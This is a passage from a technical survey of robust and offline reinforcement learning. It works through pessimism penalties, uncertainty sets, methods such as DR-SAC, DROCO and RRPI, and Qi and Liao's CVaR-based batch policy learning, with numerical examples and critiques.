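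These rates grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, fit a function, such as a neural network, to the robust values. Their algorithm keeps every function that is consistent with the data so far and acts on an optimistic one. The total shortfall in robust value over K episodes grows more slowly than K, at a rate that depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension rather than the number of states or actions. This dimension is roughly the number of times new data can reveal an error that was not visible in any earlier data. The result assumes that no kernel in the set allows a transition that is impossible in training, so function approximation does not help with states that training never reaches. KL and chi-squared sets satisfy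 this assumption automatically, while total variation sets need a further one.

### What the rates take as given

All of these results treat the radius as an input, and Shi and colleagues note that designers often pick it by hand. Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find a policy close to the best robust value. It doesn't measure whether that value is good or whether the uncertainty set contains the deployment environment. A very large radius can even make learning trivial. At a total variation radius of 1, the set contains every possible transition kernel, so the learner needs no transition samples.

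The rates also omit constants, which can be large. They describe the hardest problem of a given size, so a particular application may need far less data. They apply to expected returns under rectangular sets; static CVaR has its own bounds, such as those of Chávez and Li. For recorded data, the amount needed also depends on which states and actions the data cover.

If the radius only has to cover sampling error, robustness may require little extra data. Under Iyengar's rule, a KL radius for three possible successors and 95% confidence is about 3/n after n observations. The ordinary problem in the example requires a million observations per state and action, which gives a radius of 0.000003. This is far below (1 − γ)² = 0.0001, and unless some transitions are rarer still, the KL rate at such a radius is N₀. The comparison is only indicative, because the rates assume a radius fixed in advance.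 The large multiples in the table apply to a radius that stays at 0.2 however much data the learner collects, as it must if the environment may change by that much.

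## Learning from fixed data when the dynamics may change

A learner that has only recorded trajectories, and no simulator, cannot gather more data on actions that the behaviour policy rarely or never tried. This causes problems even if the environment does not change, because ordinary value learning favours actions whose values it has overestimated.

### Maximising over uncertain estimates

Every Q-learning update uses the highest estimate among the next actions. The estimate for a rarely tried action may be much too high or much too low, and taking the maximum favors those that are too high. Suppose that 20 actions all have a true value of 0.5, that the data contain four trials of each, and that single payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.5, and the highest of the 20 estimates is 1.43 on average. Later updates carry the excess of 0.93 back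 to earlier states. If the same excess recurs at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total error grows to 8.4.

A neural network worsens the problem because it also estimates values for actions that are absent from the data. Researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. An agent that can act would try an overvalued action, receive a low payoff and lower its estimate, but an agent learning from fixed data cannot try the action, so the mistake remains.

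The usual remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty where there is less data. Suppose that action A averages 1.0 over 400 trials and action B averages 1.2 over 4 trials. An ordinary learner picks B. With a penalty of one over the square root of the number of trials, A scores 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95 and B scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.70, so a pessimistic learner picks A.

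If single payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and nothing else is known, there is still about a 65% chance that B is the better action. Pessimism gives up this chance in exchange for a guarantee. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. Each penalised score is then a lower bound on the action's true value. The chosen action has the highest score, so its true value is at least the best action's score, which is at least the best action's true value minus twice its penalty. The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty, however poorly the data cover the other actions. A penalty of one standard error is too small for this guarantee, because about a third of estimates are wrong by more than that. In the theory, the penalty is therefore the standard error multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

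In a decision process, the penalties add up along the path of the best policy, so the data need to cover only the states and actions that this policy visits. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, credit Jin and colleagues (2021), among others, with establishing this advantage of pessimism. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to neural networks by training them to give lower values to actions outside the data.

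### Too little data or a different world

A pessimistic learner can represent its uncertainty as a set of transition kernels and plan for the worst one, as in robust dynamic programming. The set should shrink as data accumulate if it is meant to cover estimation error, but it should keep its radius if it is meant to cover changes in the dynamics, because more data from the old dynamics provide no information about how they may change.

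Suppose that a robot slipped on 10% of its recorded steps, and that its designer expects the floor at the deployment site to change the slip probability by up to 0.1. The table shows the highest slip probability that the robot would plan for, using an approximate 95% confidence interval for the estimation error:

| Recorded steps | Estimation error only | Changed floor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
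| 30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.106 | 0.20 | 0.206 |

If the new floor has a slip probability of 0.2, the confidence interval from 30 steps happens to include it but the interval from 10,000 steps does not, so collecting more data on the old floor removes an accidental protection. A fixed radius alone is not enough either, because with 30 recorded steps, the true probability on the old floor could already be 0.2, and the new floor could raise it to 0.3.

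### Double pessimism

Shi and Chi combine the two protections by adding a count-based penalty to robust value iteration. Their algorithm estimates the nominal kernel from observed frequencies, takes the worst case over a Kullback–Leibler (KL) set of fixed radius ρ around it, and then subtracts the penalty. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty for an action with n recorded trials is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

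H / (ρ√(p_min n)),

where p_min is the smallest positive frequency among the action's observed successors. An action that never occurs gets a penalty of H, which reduces its value to 0.

An ordinary penalty would be about H/√n. At ρ = 0.2 and p_min = 0.05, the robust penalty is 22 times as large, so an action needs 500 times as many trials to reach the same penalty. The robust penalty is larger because the adversary magnifies small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare events, which is also why KL sets required many samples with a simulator.

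A count only makes sense if states recur, which excludes continuous problems. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty with a second uncertainty set. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a transition kernel to the data by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence region of all kernels in the model class whose average squared distance from the fitted kernel, over the recorded states and actions, is below a limit. The limit shrinks as 1/n for n trajectories.
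3. Around each kernel in this region, place a robust set of fixed radius.
4. Score each policy by its lowest return over all these kernels, and choose the policy with the highest score.

In the slipping example, this produces the last column of the table. The confidence region limits the distance only at recorded states and actions. Elsewhere a kernel can take any form the model class allows, so unrecorded actions receive a poor score without a separate penalty. The limit on the average distance also links different states, so the confidence region is not rectangular. The method shows how much data is enough, but the minimisation can be as hard as for other non-rectangular sets.

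### What the data must cover

Robust offline methods need broader coverage than ordinary ones, because a changed kernel can lead the same policy to other states. Blanchet and colleagues measure coverage at each step of an episode by

C = max over P in the robust set of E[ (d_P(s,a) / d_data(s,a))² ],

where d_P is the distribution of states and actions under the optimal robust policy and kernel P, d_data is their distribution in the data, and the average is over the data. The largest value over all steps counts.

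Suppose the policy enters a slippery corridor with probability 0.01 under the nominal kernel and 0.2 under the worst one, and the data match its nominal behaviour exactly. If the kernel did not change, C would be 1. Under the worst kernel, C is 0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99 = 4.65, so the same accuracy requires 4.65 times as many trajectories. If no trajectory in the data enters the corridor, C is infinite.

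This condition is much stronger for total variation sets than for KL sets. A total variation adversary can send the agent to any state with probability ρ, so the data must include every state, along with the action that the optimal robust policy takes there. Coverage is "partial" only in that other actions may be missing. A KL adversary cannot add new successor states, so the data need only cover states that the policy can reach under the nominal kernel.

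In 2022, Panaganti and colleagues introduced Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI) for total variation uncertainty sets. According to Blanchet and colleagues, RFQI's guarantee requires data that cover every policy under consideration, because the method is pessimistic about changes in the dynamics but not about gaps in the data.

For total variation sets, Blanchet and colleagues prove that the loss in robust value is at most of order H²√(C·D/n), where D grows with the complexity of the model class. Halving this bound takes four times as many trajectories, and keeping it the same when episodes double in length takes up to 16 times as many. For KL sets with general function classes, their bound has an extra factor that grows exponentially with H.

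For discounted processes with finitely many states, Shi and Chi avoid the exponential factor. With a similar coverage coefficient C_rob, their algorithm comes within a small ε of the best robust value after about

|S|C_rob / (p_min(1 − γ)⁴ρ²ε²)

recorded transitions, where p_min now refers to the transitions of the optimal robust policy. In the earlier example with 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, data spread evenly over all states and actions give a C_rob of at most 10. At ε = 1, ρ = 0.2 and p_min = 0.05, the formula gives 50 trillion transitions. The newer simulator analysis by Wang and colleagues requires about 45 billion for the same problem. Since evenly spread data are nearly as informative as a simulator, most of the difference probably comes from a looser proof. The formula also grows without limit as ρ approaches 0, although the problem then turns into the ordinary one.

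### DR-SAC: a worst case inside an actor–critic

Neither theory yields a program that can control a robot with continuous actions. An actor–critic method can, because it trains one neural network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. Soft actor–critic (SAC) also rewards the actor for keeping its choices random. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, add a worst case over a KL set of fixed radius ρ. Their critic moves towards

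r + γ max over β of { −β log E[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βρ },

where V(s′) includes the reward for randomness and the average is over the nominal kernel. This is the formula from robust planning with β in place of θ. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with high robust values.

Using the formula with recorded data raises two difficulties. First, the best β differs for every state and action, and searching for it each time is slow. DR-SAC instead trains another network to output β, using the whole dataset at once. Cui and colleagues prove that optimising over all functions of the state and action gives the same average as searching separately for each state and action. In their tests, using the network cut training time by more than 98% without making the policies less robust.

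The other difficulty is that the formula takes the logarithm of an average over next states, while a recorded transition contains only one. With a single next state, the expression in braces becomes V(s′) − βρ, which is highest at β = 0, so the formula returns V(s′) with no adjustment for the worst case. In the earlier example, action A led to a state of value 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state of value 0 otherwise. Its worst-case mean at radius 0.2 was 6.7, but applying the formula to single transitions and averaging the results gives 9, the ordinary mean. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a network that generates samples like those in its training data, and draws several next states from it for each state and action.

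The fixed radius guards against changed dynamics. To handle estimation error, DR-SAC trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate, but it has no confidence region for the autoencoder's errors. It also relies on varied data, which Cui and colleagues collected with a policy that sometimes acted at random.

The tests covered five simulated control tasks, with physical parameters changed or noise added after training. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, DR-SAC averaged 240 with engine power changed by 20%, while every other method fell below 180. With power reduced by 30%, it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC, although such a ratio can be large because the lower score is close to 0. The gain was smaller on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. When the damping of a joint changed by up to 50%, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300, while SAC fell below 5,950.

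DR-SAC also trained much faster than RFQI, taking 4 minutes instead of 93 on Cartpole and 36 instead of 238 on LunarLander. DR-SAC took about two to two and a half times as long as ordinary SAC, whereas RFQI took 11 to 14 times as long as ordinary Fitted Q-Iteration (FQI). RFQI was slower mainly because it needed 1,000 optimisation steps per update to find its worst case, compared with 5 for DR-SAC. The scores are harder to compare because FQI and RFQI did badly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even in the unchanged environments. Their implementation may have kept them too close to the recorded actions, many of which were random.

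The guarantee does not explain all of these results. The convergence proof assumes finitely many actions and exact updates, and a KL set excludes any kernel that can reach next states the original kernel cannot. Pendulum is deterministic, so changing the pendulum's length leads to such states, and no KL set around the original kernel contains the changed one, however large the radius. The autoencoder spreads probability over nearby states, so it may happen to cover the change.

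### DROCO: robust in training and in use

A set based on the distance between states avoids this limitation, since it can include next states that are close to the observed ones. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, use such a set to learn from scarce data from a target environment, such as a real robot, and plentiful data from a source environment with different dynamics, such as an imperfect simulator. The target environment can also change after training, for example if the robot wears out.

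Their preliminary experiment showed how fragile an existing method was. They trained it to control Hopper, a one-legged robot, and then restricted the robot's joints. The method's score fell by 41% under a medium restriction and by 72% under a severe one. With only a tenth of the target data, the score fell further at every level of restriction.

DROCO uses the ordinary update for target transitions, restricted to actions in the data. For a source transition, it replaces the observed next state with the lowest-valued state within distance ε. If this neighbourhood contains every next state that the target environment could produce, the source data cannot lead the learner to overestimate values in the target environment. A larger ε than this requires also protects against later changes. For example, if the simulator's next states are up to 0.3 away from the robot's and ε is 0.5, wear can move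 the robot's next states by up to another 0.2 and the neighbourhood will still contain them.

This rule protects against kernels that move every possible next state by at most ε, and the guarantee for deployment needs the same condition. The rule is not equivalent to a worst case over all kernels within a Wasserstein distance of ε, although Qiao and colleagues present it that way, because the Wasserstein distance limits only the average distance that probability moves. Suppose the next state is certain and has value 10, ε is 1 metre, and a cliff with value 0 lies 1.5 metres away. The rule gives 10 because no state within 1 metre is dangerous. An adversary with a limit on the average distance can move two thirds of the probability over the cliff, which lowers the mean to 3.3.

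Instead of a fixed ε, the working algorithm uses an ensemble of dynamics models, trained on the target data from different random starting points. For each source transition, every model predicts the next state that the target environment would have produced. The algorithm computes the gap between the value of the observed next state and the lowest value among the predicted states, then subtracts a fraction β of that gap from the observed state's value. If the observed next state is worth 10 and the models predict states worth 9, 8 and 7, the gap is 3, so the update uses 7 at β = 1 and 8.5 at β = 0.5. A loss function that grows less steeply for large errors limits the influence of extreme estimates.

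When an ensemble replaces ε, its models agree more closely as target data accumulate, and the penalty comes to reflect only the difference between source and target. The method then lacks the fixed allowance for later wear that ε provided, so the evidence for robustness after deployment is mainly experimental.

In the unchanged target environment, DROCO had the best score on 9 of 16 datasets whose source robots had restricted joints. Its scores averaged 69.1, compared with 60.6 for OTDF, the next best method. Qiao and colleagues then changed the target environment for a HalfCheetah policy. The table shows the scores that their reported percentage losses imply:

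| Method | Unchanged | Slightly altered body | Strongest attack on the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| OTDF | 79.6 | 29.9 | 21.0 |
| IGDF | 47.6 | 10.0 | 7.6 |

OTDF performs better if nothing changes, and DROCO performs better after either change. The attack moves the robot to the lowest-valued nearby state, which closely resembles the disturbance in DROCO's training rule. DROCO also lost less of its score when the joints were slightly restricted, as in its source data (19%), than when the body was altered (42%). On harder tasks involving mazes or a robotic hand, neither DROCO nor the other methods achieved useful results.

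### Robust Regularized Policy Iteration

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty set that consists only of the models in an ensemble. Each model gives a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The models disagree where data are scarce, so using the worst of them lowers the action's value. With plentiful data they nearly agree, and the worst case is close to the ordinary estimate.

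Alternating between finding the exact worst case and improving the policy would be slow, so the method, RRPI, limits how far the policy can move in each round. It starts from a reference policy μ and moves the action values towards

r + γ · min over p in the ensemble of E_p[ α log E_μ[exp(Q(s′,a′)/α)] ].

The expression inside the outer average lies between the mean and the maximum of the next action values. If μ chooses with equal probability between actions worth 0 and 1, and α is 1, the expression equals 0.62. A smaller α brings it closer to the maximum. The new policy multiplies the probability of each action under μ by exp(Q/α), then rescales. In this example, that raises the better action's probability from 50% to 73%. The new policy is the reference for the next round.

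With exact calculations, the robust value never falls from one round to the next. The new policy maximizes the worst-case return minus a penalty for differing from the previous policy, μ. The penalty is zero at μ, so the new policy's penalized return is at least the robust value of μ. Removing the penalty cannot lower that return, so the new policy's robust value is also at least that of μ.

In practice, RRPI picks the worst model separately at every update. The adversary can therefore switch between models during an episode, as in a rectangular set, and produce a combination worse than any single model. This makes the policy more cautious, but it does not help where all the models have the same error.

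Lin and colleagues tested RRPI on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot simulations. RRPI averaged 89.1, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, an earlier method that also uses a set of plausible models, and 73.7 for conservative Q-learning. The lead over PMDB is small and uneven. RRPI scored higher on 11 datasets but lower on five of the six for HalfCheetah. Using the worst model contributes to the performance, since picking a random one instead reduced scores by 1% to 72%, depending on the dataset, and made results vary more between training runs.

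Lin and colleagues suggest that robust optimisation gives better resilience to extreme changes in transitions. Their results show protection against estimation error, but they report no test with changed dynamics. As more data arrive, the ensemble contracts around the transition kernel that generated the data, so a designer who expects a shift would have to widen the uncertainty set deliberately.

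### Should the policy stay fixed after deployment?

All these methods produce a policy that stops learning once it is in use. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that when a policy can keep improving through interaction, offline training should instead produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that remembers what happens, tries uncertain actions and corrects its mistakes. A pessimistic policy may give a promising action almost no probability, so later training rarely tries it and cannot discover its value.

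The two-action example shows how much a policy can gain by adapting. Suppose A is worth 1.0, B is equally likely to be worth 0.7 or 1.7, and one trial of B reveals which. Over ten decisions, a pessimistic policy that always takes A earns 10, and a policy that always takes B earns 12 on average. A policy that tries B once and then keeps the better action earns 13.35 on average.

Ni and colleagues suggest a Bayesian version of this idea. The learner starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities with the recorded data, and looks for the policy with the highest average return. Because new observations change the probabilities, the best policy depends on its history. This policy tries an uncertain action when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss from trying it. This approach also addresses a weakness of robust dynamic programming,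 which does not account for what a policy with memory could learn about an unknown but fixed kernel.

As recorded data accumulate, Bayesian probabilities concentrate on the old kernel, just as a confidence region does. A Bayesian policy therefore accounts for changed dynamics only if the initial assumptions allow the kernel to change between recording and deployment.

Exploration is also much less attractive when mistakes are irreversible. Suppose that each use of B carries a 5% chance of a crash with a penalty of 100. The expected crash penalty on the first trial is then 5, which is more than the 3.35 that adaptation gained over always taking A. Four recorded trials without a crash would not rule out this risk, since a 5% crash rate would still produce four safe trials 81% of the time. A Bayesian learner would avoid B if it assigned the crash a realistic probability, but with so few trials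 that probability depends mostly on its prior.

Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may remain necessary and that it suits the safety requirements of high-stakes uses. They limit their argument to policies that will continue to learn. They also acknowledge that exact Bayesian calculations are usually infeasible and that weaker pessimism brings back overestimated values, although long simulated trajectories may reduce the overestimation. Much of the evidence for adaptation so far comes from small problems similar to the two-action example, and few benchmarks measure improvement over several episodes.

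Their case is persuasive for a recommendation system, where a bad suggestion does little harm, but a pessimistic policy is the safer starting point for drug dosing or a heavy robot near people. Such a policy can still use memory without deliberate experiments. For example, a robot can infer from its ordinary steps that a floor is slippery and slow down. If it also has to explore, a shield like the one Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built can restrict it to actions with an acceptable worst-case risk, provided the shield's intervals allow for the new dynamics.

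## Batch learning for unknown horizons and starting states

In the mobile health example from the first section, people will use a policy learned in a pilot study, but their starting states and length of use are unknown. A shop faces a similar problem when it learns a reorder rule from one season of sales for use in new branches, which open with different stocks and stay open for unknown periods. The transition kernel may stay the same in both cases. Qi and Liao designed a batch method for unknown starting states and horizons.

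### Which average to maximise

Let η_T(G) be the average reward per step over T steps when the starting state has distribution G. The best policy can depend on both T and G. The dependence on G comes from limiting the form of the policy. If a policy can choose a separate action in every state, one policy maximises the discounted return from every start. With a rule that has few parameters, such as a logistic function of a person's recent activity and mood, improving the choice of action in some states can worsen it in others, so the best parameters depend on where people start.

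Neither standard objective requires choosing T, but each has a drawback. Discounting is equivalent to averaging over a random horizon with a mean length of 1/(1 − γ), which is only ten steps at γ = 0.9. The long-run average reward depends on neither the start nor the horizon, but it ignores everything that happens in any finite period, so two policies with the same average can differ greatly over the first year.

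Qi and Liao start from the lowest η over all starting distributions and all horizons of at least T steps. For T = 1, this minimum is the lowest possible reward, whatever the policy. As T grows, it approaches the long-run average. For values of T in between, the minimum is hard to compute, so they replace the set of averages with a slightly larger one that is easier to handle.

### A ball around the stationary distribution

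The reward in their model depends only on the current state, so η_T(G) depends only on the share of the T steps that the process spends in each state. As T grows, these shares approach the policy's stationary distribution d^π from any start. All sufficiently long runs therefore have shares within a small total variation distance of d^π. The criterion takes the worst case over every distribution u within distance c:

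max over π of min over u of E_u[R(S)], where u is within total variation distance c of d^π.

The distribution u can include only states that occur under d^π.

The speed of convergence determines how large c must be. Suppose that, from every start, the distribution of the state at step t is within C₀αᵗ of d^π. Averaging this bound over T steps gives a distance of at most

C₀α / ((1 − α)T).

In Qi and Liao's example, C₀ = 1, α = 0.9 and T = 100, so c = 0.09 is enough. With the same constants, c = 0.1 covers horizons of at least 90 steps, c = 0.3 those of at least 30, and c = 0.5 those of at least 18. The criterion is the long-run average at c = 0, but at c = 1 it equals the lowest reward whatever the policy, so it cannot be used to compare policies. Qi and Liao leave estimating α and C₀ from data to future work, so a designer has to guess how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

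The construction requires that every candidate policy have a single stationary distribution and that every state that occurs early in a run recur in the long run. An app that users can abandon for good violates the second condition. Everyone eventually quits under every policy, so all policies have the same stationary distribution.

### From the worst case to a tail mean

The worst case has the same form as in robust planning with total variation sets. The adversary moves probability c from the highest rewards to the lowest, R_min, which gives

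lowest mean = c·R_min + (1 − c)·CVaR at level 1 − c of R(S), with S drawn from d^π.

Here the formula applies once, to the stationary distribution, instead of at every transition. In effect, R_min replaces the rewards on the policy's highest-reward fraction c of steps.

Two policies show the effect at c = 0.2:

| Policy | Stationary rewards | Mean | CVaR at level 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
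| A | 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 or 1.3 with probabilities 0.02, 0.98 | 1.274 | 1.268 | 1.014 |

For A, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from 2 to 0, which lowers the mean by 0.4. For B, it moves the same amount from 1.3 to 0, which lowers the mean by 0.26. B therefore has the better worst case here, despite its lower nominal mean. If c is below 0.18, A has the better worst case instead.

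Qi and Liao assume that R_min is the same for every policy, so the first term is a constant and maximising the CVaR alone gives the best policy. This assumption excludes policies that never visit the worst states. Suppose policy C always earns 1.2. Its worst case is also 1.2, because its stationary distribution contains no lower reward. Maximising CVaR still selects B, which has a higher CVaR but a worst case of only 1.014. If deployment could bring C into a state with reward 0, C's worst case would be 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and B would be the better choice.

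The CVaR here applies to the reward at a single step, whereas in the methods above it applies to the return of a whole episode. A policy whose rewards vary from step to step can have a low CVaR even if every long run gives nearly the same average reward.

### Evaluating a policy from another policy's data

The threshold formula for CVaR turns the problem into one about averages. For a threshold β, replace each reward R with the modified reward

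β − (β − R)₊/(1 − c)

and let M(β,π) be its long-run average under π. The highest M over β is the CVaR. For policy A, the best β is 2, and the rewards 0, 1 and 2 become −0.5, 0.75 and 2, which average 1.25.

The remaining difficulty is that the behaviour policy, not π, produced the data. One remedy weights each recorded trajectory by its probability under π divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. This weight is a product of one ratio per action, so it becomes extreme as trajectories lengthen. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a deterministic policy agrees with all 24 actions of a recorded trajectory in only about one of every 16.8 million trajectories. Qi and Liao avoid these products by adapting an estimator from *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2020), which combines two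 quantities.

The first is the relative value function Q(s,a), the total amount by which the modified rewards exceed their long-run average after the process starts with action a in state s. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) + M = E[ modified reward + Σₐ′ π(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′) ]

Adding a constant to Q leaves this equation unchanged, so the method sets Q to 0 at one chosen state and action. Solving the equation with recorded transitions gives an estimate of M, but this estimate is biased if the model for Q is wrong.

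The second is the density ratio

ω(s,a) = d^π(s)π(a|s) / d_data(s,a),

which compares how often π and the data visit each state and action. Weighting recorded steps by ω makes their average match the long-run average under π. Because ω concerns single steps, it does not grow with the length of the trajectory.

The ratio contains the unknown d^π, but one more step under π leaves a stationary distribution unchanged. With the correct weights, the average of any function f(S,A) over the data therefore equals its average one step later, when π chooses the next action. Qi and Liao look for a function H that minimises the mean square, over the data, of

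1 − H(s,a) + E[H(S′,A′) | s,a], with A′ drawn from π.

The conditions for a minimum are exactly these balance equations, so the minimised expression is proportional to ω.

### Why two chances are better than one

The final estimate adds a correction to each modified reward and takes a weighted average over all recorded transitions:

M̂ = Σ ω̂ [ modified reward + Û ] / Σ ω̂

Here Û is the estimated change in relative value, Σₐ′ π(a′|s′)Q̂(s′,a′) − Q̂(s,a). The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that only one of Q̂ and the weights needs to be correct. If Q̂ is correct, the Bellman equation implies that the expression in brackets has mean M for every state and action, so the estimate is correct even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are correct, the weighted average of Û is 0 for any Q̂, so the weighted average of the rewards is M.

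A process with a single action shows this in numbers. It has a state Good with reward 1 and a state Bad with reward 0, and the next state is always equally likely to be either. The long-run average is 0.5. Suppose each recording has two steps and starts in Bad. Good then makes up a quarter of the recorded states, and the plain average is 0.25. The correct weights are 2 for Good and 2/3 for Bad, and the correct difference in relative value is 1. With c = 0 and plenty of data, the estimates are:

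| Weights | Relative value of Good over Bad | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 (correct) | 0.5 |
| Correct | 3 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| All equal (wrong) | 1 (correct) | 0.5 |
| All equal (wrong) | 3 (wrong) | 1.0 |

The combination also helps when both estimates are only approximately correct. Qi and Liao estimate both functions with flexible nonparametric models, whose errors shrink more slowly than 1/√N for N recorded steps. The bias of M̂ depends on the product of the two errors, which shrinks faster than 1/√N. In large samples, M̂ reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest variance possible without assuming a parametric model.

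### Searching for the best policy

The learner has to maximise M̂ over both β and the policy. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Fix the policy and find the best β. M̂ is piecewise linear in β, so it is enough to check the rewards in the data.
2. Fix β and improve the policy's parameters with a gradient-based optimiser, starting from several random points.
3. Stop when the parameters barely change.

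For two actions, the policy is a logistic function of the state, with bounded parameters so that both actions keep positive probability.

This alternation can stop at the wrong policy, even with exact values of M. Policies A and B give:

| Policy | M at β = 1.3 | M at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.988 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.268 | 1.093 |

If the search starts with A, the first step sets β to 2. A scores higher than B at that threshold, so the search stays with A even though B has the higher CVaR. Starting the search from several values of β would help, but using several random starts in the second step does not, because A is the better policy at β = 2.

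The same difficulty arises when the model is known. Xia and Glynn (2022) showed in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* that optimising the CVaR of the steady-state cost is equivalent to an average-cost problem whose cost function depends on the policy's value-at-risk. Because changing the policy changes the cost function, ordinary dynamic programming does not apply. Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023) report in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm from the 2022 paper finds local optima quickly. Their paper covers the risk-seeking version, which maximises the mean of the best rewards. Two linear programs solve that problem, but the best policy may have to randomise between two actions. *Burning RED* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to optimise the lower-tail CVaR of the per-step reward.

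Computation also limits the size of the data. Each new policy requires new estimates of Q and ω, which involve matrices with one row and one column per recorded step. A study with 100 people and 200 decisions per person would produce matrices with 400 million entries. Qi and Liao acknowledge the demands on computation and memory.

### The regret bound and its conditions

The regret of the learned policy is the amount by which its criterion falls short of the best in the policy class. Qi and Liao prove that, with probability at least 1 − 1/N, the regret is at most a constant times

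log(N) · √( (V + 1)σ²/N ).

V measures the complexity of the policy class, and σ² is the largest variance of the estimator's terms over all policies and thresholds. N is the number of trajectories times their length, so a study can collect longer records instead of recruiting more people. log(N)/√N is 0.26 at N = 600 and 0.045 at N = 60,000. The bound applies to the exact maximiser of M̂, which the alternating search may not find. Setting c to 0 gives a bound for the ordinary long-run average, although a remark after the theorem has c = 1 by mistake.

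A longer record can make up for having fewer people only if everyone follows the same transition kernel. A ten-year record of one person provides no evidence about how others respond to prompts unless the state includes the traits that make people's responses differ.

The conditions on the data are also strict. The recorded process must already be stationary, whereas a pilot study usually begins when participants enrol. The behaviour policy must also visit every state and action with some minimum density. Randomising prompts helps with the actions, but if a safety rule blocked all prompts while participants were driving, the density ratio would be infinite for any policy that sends prompts to drivers. The policy class must therefore exclude such policies. Pessimistic methods have weaker requirements. Shi and Chi's algorithm, for example, needs data only on what the best robust policy does.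 Qi and Liao apply no penalty for scarce data, so their search can favour a policy whose estimated value is too high by chance.

### The simulation

Qi and Liao tested the method on a process with two actions and a state of two numbers, S₁ and S₂. They trained policies with c = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on 25 trajectories of 24 steps with randomly chosen actions, and compared them with two baselines. One maximised the long-run average with the method of Liao and colleagues, and the other, V-learning, maximised the discounted return with γ = 0.9. They ran each policy on 1,000 test trajectories and computed average rewards over horizons from 50 to 100 steps.

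When test runs started from the same normal distribution as the training data, all methods performed similarly, with the robust ones slightly ahead. An earlier version of the paper reports the same result for c = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In a second test, the starting states came from a t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which produces far more extreme values. The robust policies outperformed both baselines at every horizon in this test. Qi and Liao attribute this to the uncertainty set, which allows for any starting distribution.

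The evidence is weaker than it looks. V-learning optimised for a mean horizon of ten steps, but the tests used horizons of at least 50. The t-distribution used for starting states has infinite variance, so a few extreme starts among the 1,000 can determine an average. The theory assumes bounded rewards, but the reward, 2S₁ + S₂, has no lower limit. R_min is therefore minus infinity, which makes the worst case minus infinity for every policy at any c above 0, so only the CVaR part of the criterion distinguishes between policies.

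The equations themselves raise a further problem. With action A equal to 0 or 1, the next state is

S₁′ = ¾(2A − 1)S₁ + ¼S₁S₂ + noise

S₂′ = ¾(1 − 2A)S₂ − ¼S₁S₂ + noise

Once both numbers exceed 8 in absolute value, each grows by at least 25% per step under either action, ignoring noise, and the growth accelerates. Normally distributed noise can push the state into this region from anywhere, so the process as printed has no stationary distribution and the criterion is undefined. From (10, 10), with action 1 at every step and no noise, the first four rewards are 30, 32.5, −191 and about −17,900. A t-distributed number with 2 degrees of freedom exceeds 10 in absolute value about 1% of the time, so extreme starts should have occurred in the second test. Yet Qi and Liao report much larger average rewards in the second test than in the first. Their code may have used different equations or cut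 off extreme values. Because we don't know which, the second test is weak support for the method.

### One radius for every policy

A deeper problem is that the ball has the same radius around every policy's stationary distribution, although the effect of the starting state fades much faster under some policies than others. Suppose that policy Slow switches between a state with reward 0 and a state with reward 2 with probability 0.01 at each step. Policy Fast switches between states with rewards 0 and 1.7 with probability 0.5. Both spend half their time in each state in the long run.

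The designer wants good average rewards over at least 100 steps from any start. From the bad state, Slow spends only 28.3% of the first 100 steps in the good one, so c has to be at least 0.217 to cover it. The results are:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Worst case at c = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Worst case at c = 0.217 | 0.566 | 0.481 |
| True lowest average over 100 or more steps | 0.566 | 0.842 |

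Fast is much better for the designer's purpose, but the criterion ranks Slow higher at every c below 0.5. At c = 0.217, the worst case is exact for Slow but far too low for Fast, because the starting state can shift Fast's shares over 100 steps by only 0.005. The lower bound on the reward is valid for both policies, but it doesn't rank them by their true robustness. Setting a separate radius for each policy would correct the ranking, but it would require an estimate of how quickly each policy converges.

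### When the dynamics change

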